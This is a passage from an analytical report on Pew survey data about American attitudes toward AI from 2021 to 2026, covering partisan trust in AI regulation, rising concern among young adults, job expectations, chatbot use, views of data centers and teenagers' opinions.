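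Democrats may also have been reacting to policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI risks in January 2025, and The Washington Times (2026) describes an administration focused on deregulation and competition with other countries. Democrats were more worried than Republicans about weak regulation in 2024, so they had reason to lose confidence whatever they thought of Trump. The Next Web (2026) links the 67% to the government's failure to produce coherent federal rules. That may explain some of the Democrats' loss of confidence, but it doesn't explain why Republicans became more confident over the same period, unless they thought a lighter approach was more effective.

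Party loyalty does not account for all of the distrust, because most supporters of the president's own party lacked confidence in both years: 54% of Democrats under Biden and 61% of Republicans under Trump. Among supporters of the party out of power, the share rose from 70% to 74%. Distrust therefore grew by 7 points on the president's side and 4 points on the other, close to the overall rise of 5. These results are consistent with a widespread distrust of government that grew slightly, along with a partisan effect that switched sides when the presidency changed hands. Two surveys are too few to confirm this, especially as AI policy changed along with the president.

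Later polls also found distrust of both parties and, across party lines, of big technology companies. In Labow's figures from September 2026, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party they trusted to handle it well, 39% said neither, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% chose the Republicans. Millman (2026) reports the distrust of technology companies in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*.

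Pew's 2026 survey did not include experts, and the results of the 2024 expert survey are not broken down by party. Experts and the public had similarly low confidence in the government before the election, but these surveys cannot show whether experts' confidence has also changed since.

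## How American opinion has moved since the comparison

Pew does not appear to have surveyed AI experts again since 2024, and Pew Research Center's staff page for McClain lists no such study. Its 2026 figures therefore cover the public alone. Every year since 2021 Pew has asked the public its concern-excitement question: does the increased use of AI in daily life make people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results so far:

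| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 15 points over the whole period, and 14 of those points came in the eight months between the second and third surveys. Since then it has stayed between 50% and 52%. The margin of error for a change between two surveys is wider than the margin for either one. The 2024 survey had a margin of 1.6 points, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the topline for the June 2026 survey, gives 1.8, so the margin for the change is

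√(1.6² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.4

A rise from 51% to 52% is well within the margin of error. The fall in excitement from 11% to 9% may be real, because the margin is narrower for percentages this low (about 1.4 points here), but rounding could account for part of it. TechSpot's *Pew survey* presented 52% as where Americans "now" stand, although the figure was already 52% in 2023.

Pew changed its methods twice during these years, but neither change coincided with the jump in concern. In 2021 the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. Pew dropped this wording before the 2022 survey, and concern barely changed between the two surveys. Pew ran the panel entirely online until June 2024, lending tablets and data plans to people without home internet, and then added telephone interviews. Only about 4% of respondents in August 2024 and June 2026 answered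 by phone.

OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 survey, so concern jumped as chatbots became famous. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, so few people can have been reacting to their own experience. News coverage is a more likely cause, but hearing about AI does not seem to raise concern by itself. The share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% to 33% during the jump. It then rose to 48% by February 2026, while concern stayed level.

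### Young adults and jobs

The steady total since 2023 hides opposite movements among age groups. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

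McClain and Park emphasise the rise in concern among adults under 30, who were the least concerned age group in 2024 but by 2026 were about as concerned as people over 65. The share of young adults who were more excited than concerned fell from 19% to 11% over the same two years. They don't discuss the 12-point fall in concern since 2023 among people aged 50 to 64, which helped keep overall concern flat.

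Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for the June survey lists no margins of error by age. The margin for under-30s was 4.3 points in a larger Pew survey that February, so it was probably about 5 in June. The 16-point rise since 2024 is far too large to be due to chance. McClain and Park's statement that a majority of young adults are now more concerned than excited is less certain, because 55% exceeds 50% by only just more than that margin.

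Some of the rise could come from people turning 18 and replacing those who turn 30 and leave the age group. But fewer than one in six members were replaced between the 2024 and 2026 surveys. Even if the newcomers were 30 points more concerned than the people they replaced, this would add only about 5 points, so most of the rise must come from young adults changing their minds.

Expectations about jobs also worsened. In June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Pew asked the question the same way both times, and the increase is well beyond sampling error. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. The share of all adults expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%, and the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%. Among experts, 39% expected fewer jobs in 2024.

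McClain and Park do not test whether fear for jobs is behind young adults' growing concern, but their figures are consistent with it. The age groups in which expectations about jobs worsened most are also those in which concern rose most:

| Age | Change in "fewer jobs", 2024–2026 | Change in "more concerned", 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 points | +4 points |
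| 65 and over | +5 points | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 points | −9 points |

Four groups are too few to establish a link, and people who have become more negative about AI for other reasons may also expect it to destroy more jobs. People aged 50 to 64 became less concerned even though 72% of them expected fewer jobs, so expecting job losses does not always make people more concerned about AI.

### Chatbot use and expected effects

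In Pew's survey of 17 to 23 February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that Americans were using AI much more but were still pessimistic about it. Response rates were similar to those in 2024.

In the 2026 survey, 49% of adults said they used AI chatbots, compared with 33% in August 2024, but the questions differed. In 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, and counted everyone else as non-users. In 2026 it asked everyone whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count as a user under the old wording but probably not under the new one. The new wording should therefore have lowered the 2026 figure, so usage may have grown by more than 16 points.

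Pew's figures for ChatGPT alone rose similarly, from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, with the same change of wording in 2026. An earlier survey listed on McClain's staff page found growing use of ChatGPT for work, learning and entertainment, especially among adults under 30.

About a quarter of adults used a chatbot every day in 2026. Searching for information was the most common purpose (42% of all adults), and 38% of employed adults used chatbots at work. One in ten used them for emotional support. Among users, 36% enjoyed using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, while 25% enjoyed it little or not at all. Among non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason and 54% cited worries about their personal information.

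Most adults (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. More adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years (40%) than a positive one (16%), and 31% expected both equally. They were less pessimistic about its effect on themselves, which 31% expected to be negative and 23% positive.

The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect was 35% in 2024 and 40% in 2026, but a change in the question's wording could explain a difference that small. Pew asked about "the U.S." in 2024 and about "society" in 2026, and a person could expect AI to strengthen the country's economy while damaging social life. The answers about personal effects are even harder to compare, because in 2024 Pew asked whether AI was more likely to harm or benefit people and did not offer "equally positive and negative".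 The question about pace has no earlier results to compare with.

Respondents may also be thinking of a different technology than before. In earlier surveys, Pew gave people a short description of AI before asking how much they had heard about it. In February 2026, Pew left out the description and asked what came to mind first. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. Even when a question's wording has stayed the same, people may have gone from judging face recognition or film robots to judging ChatGPT.

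Answers were most lopsided on personal data, with 71% expecting the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expecting it to become more secure. Gottfried and colleagues describe this as a long-standing worry and link to Pew's October 2023 report on data privacy. The question did not say who might misuse the information, so it covers both criminals who steal data and companies that collect it.

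In January 2026 Pew also asked about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, for the first time. Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas*, a report on 8,512 adults that McClain co-wrote, found opinion divided by subject:

| Effect of data centers on | Mostly bad | Mostly good |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% |
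| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 25% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 23% |

A quarter of adults had heard nothing about data centers. Among those who had heard a lot, 67% were negative about energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. In February, by contrast, people who had heard a lot about AI itself were more likely to expect it to have a positive effect on them than those who had heard a little (29% compared with 17%). Data centers also run ordinary internet services, so answers about them are only partly about AI.

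### Why the age group that uses AI most is the most negative

Two thirds of adults under 30 used chatbots in February 2026, more than in any other age group, yet they were also the most pessimistic:

| Age | Use chatbots | Negative for society | Positive for society | Negative for them | Positive for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% | 37% | 20% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% | 30% | 26% |
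| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% | 28% | 24% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% | 28% | 17% |

Part of the difference comes from older people's uncertainty. Among adults over 65, 29% were unsure how AI would affect them, compared with 12% of those under 30. Excluding people who were unsure, about 42% of the youngest group and 39% of the oldest expected to be worse off, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the youngest group was still more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, at 52% compared with about 44% in each of the other age groups.

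The figures also don't show that using chatbots makes young people pessimistic, or even that the pessimists are the users. Since 66% of under-30s used chatbots and 48% expected harm to society, at least 14% must have done both:

66% + 48% − 100% = 14%

The rest of the pessimists could in principle all be people who don't use chatbots. Pew's table breaks down answers about society by age, party and awareness of AI, but not by chatbot use.

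Political leaning explains little of the difference between age groups. Democrats were 6 points more likely than Republicans to expect a negative effect on society (43% v 37%), so even an age group made up entirely of Democrats would probably fall short of 48%. Concern about jobs is a more likely explanation, because someone aged 25 will spend the next 20 years working, while most people over 65 will be retired.

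TechSpot, citing a Pew study from September 2025, reports that 61% of young adults thought AI could harm creative thinking. In February 2026, a quarter of adults under 30 said chatbots helped their own creativity and a fifth said they hurt it, a closer split than in older groups. People can find a tool useful for an essay or a job application and still dislike its effect on them. They may also feel they have to use it because classmates and colleagues do, although Pew did not ask about this.

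Yam and colleagues found that young adults had also become more pessimistic since 2022 about AI's effect on patients' health. This result comes from the same June 2026 survey as McClain and Park's, so it shows that the pessimism is broad but does not confirm it with a new sample.

Teenagers use chatbots about as much as young adults do. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, and 64% used chatbots. When asked about the next 20 years, 36% expected AI to have a positive effect on them and 15% expected a negative one. They were more divided about its effect on society, with 31% expecting a positive effect and 26% a negative one. Teenagers were less negative than adults under 30 despite similar use, which suggests that heavy use alone doesn't turn people against AI.

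Teenagers who expected AI to have a negative effect on society gave reasons similar to the worries of young adults. About a third mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking and creativity, and a quarter mentioned jobs. The optimists most often said AI would make life easier. More than half of all teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, and hardly any found them unhelpful. But few have probably looked for a full-time job yet in a market affected by AI.

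Pew asked teenagers and adults almost identical questions about AI's effects on society and on them personally, but recruited the two groups differently. It recruited the teenagers through parents on a panel run by Ipsos, another survey firm, and required a parent's consent. The teenagers also answered four to five months before the adults, during a year in which concern among under-30s rose by 8 points. These differences could explain some of the 22-point gap between the 26% of teenagers and 48% of young adults who expected harm to society, but probably not all of it. Pew reports young adults as a single group, so its figures can't show whether 19-year-olds think more like 16-year-olds or 28-year-olds.
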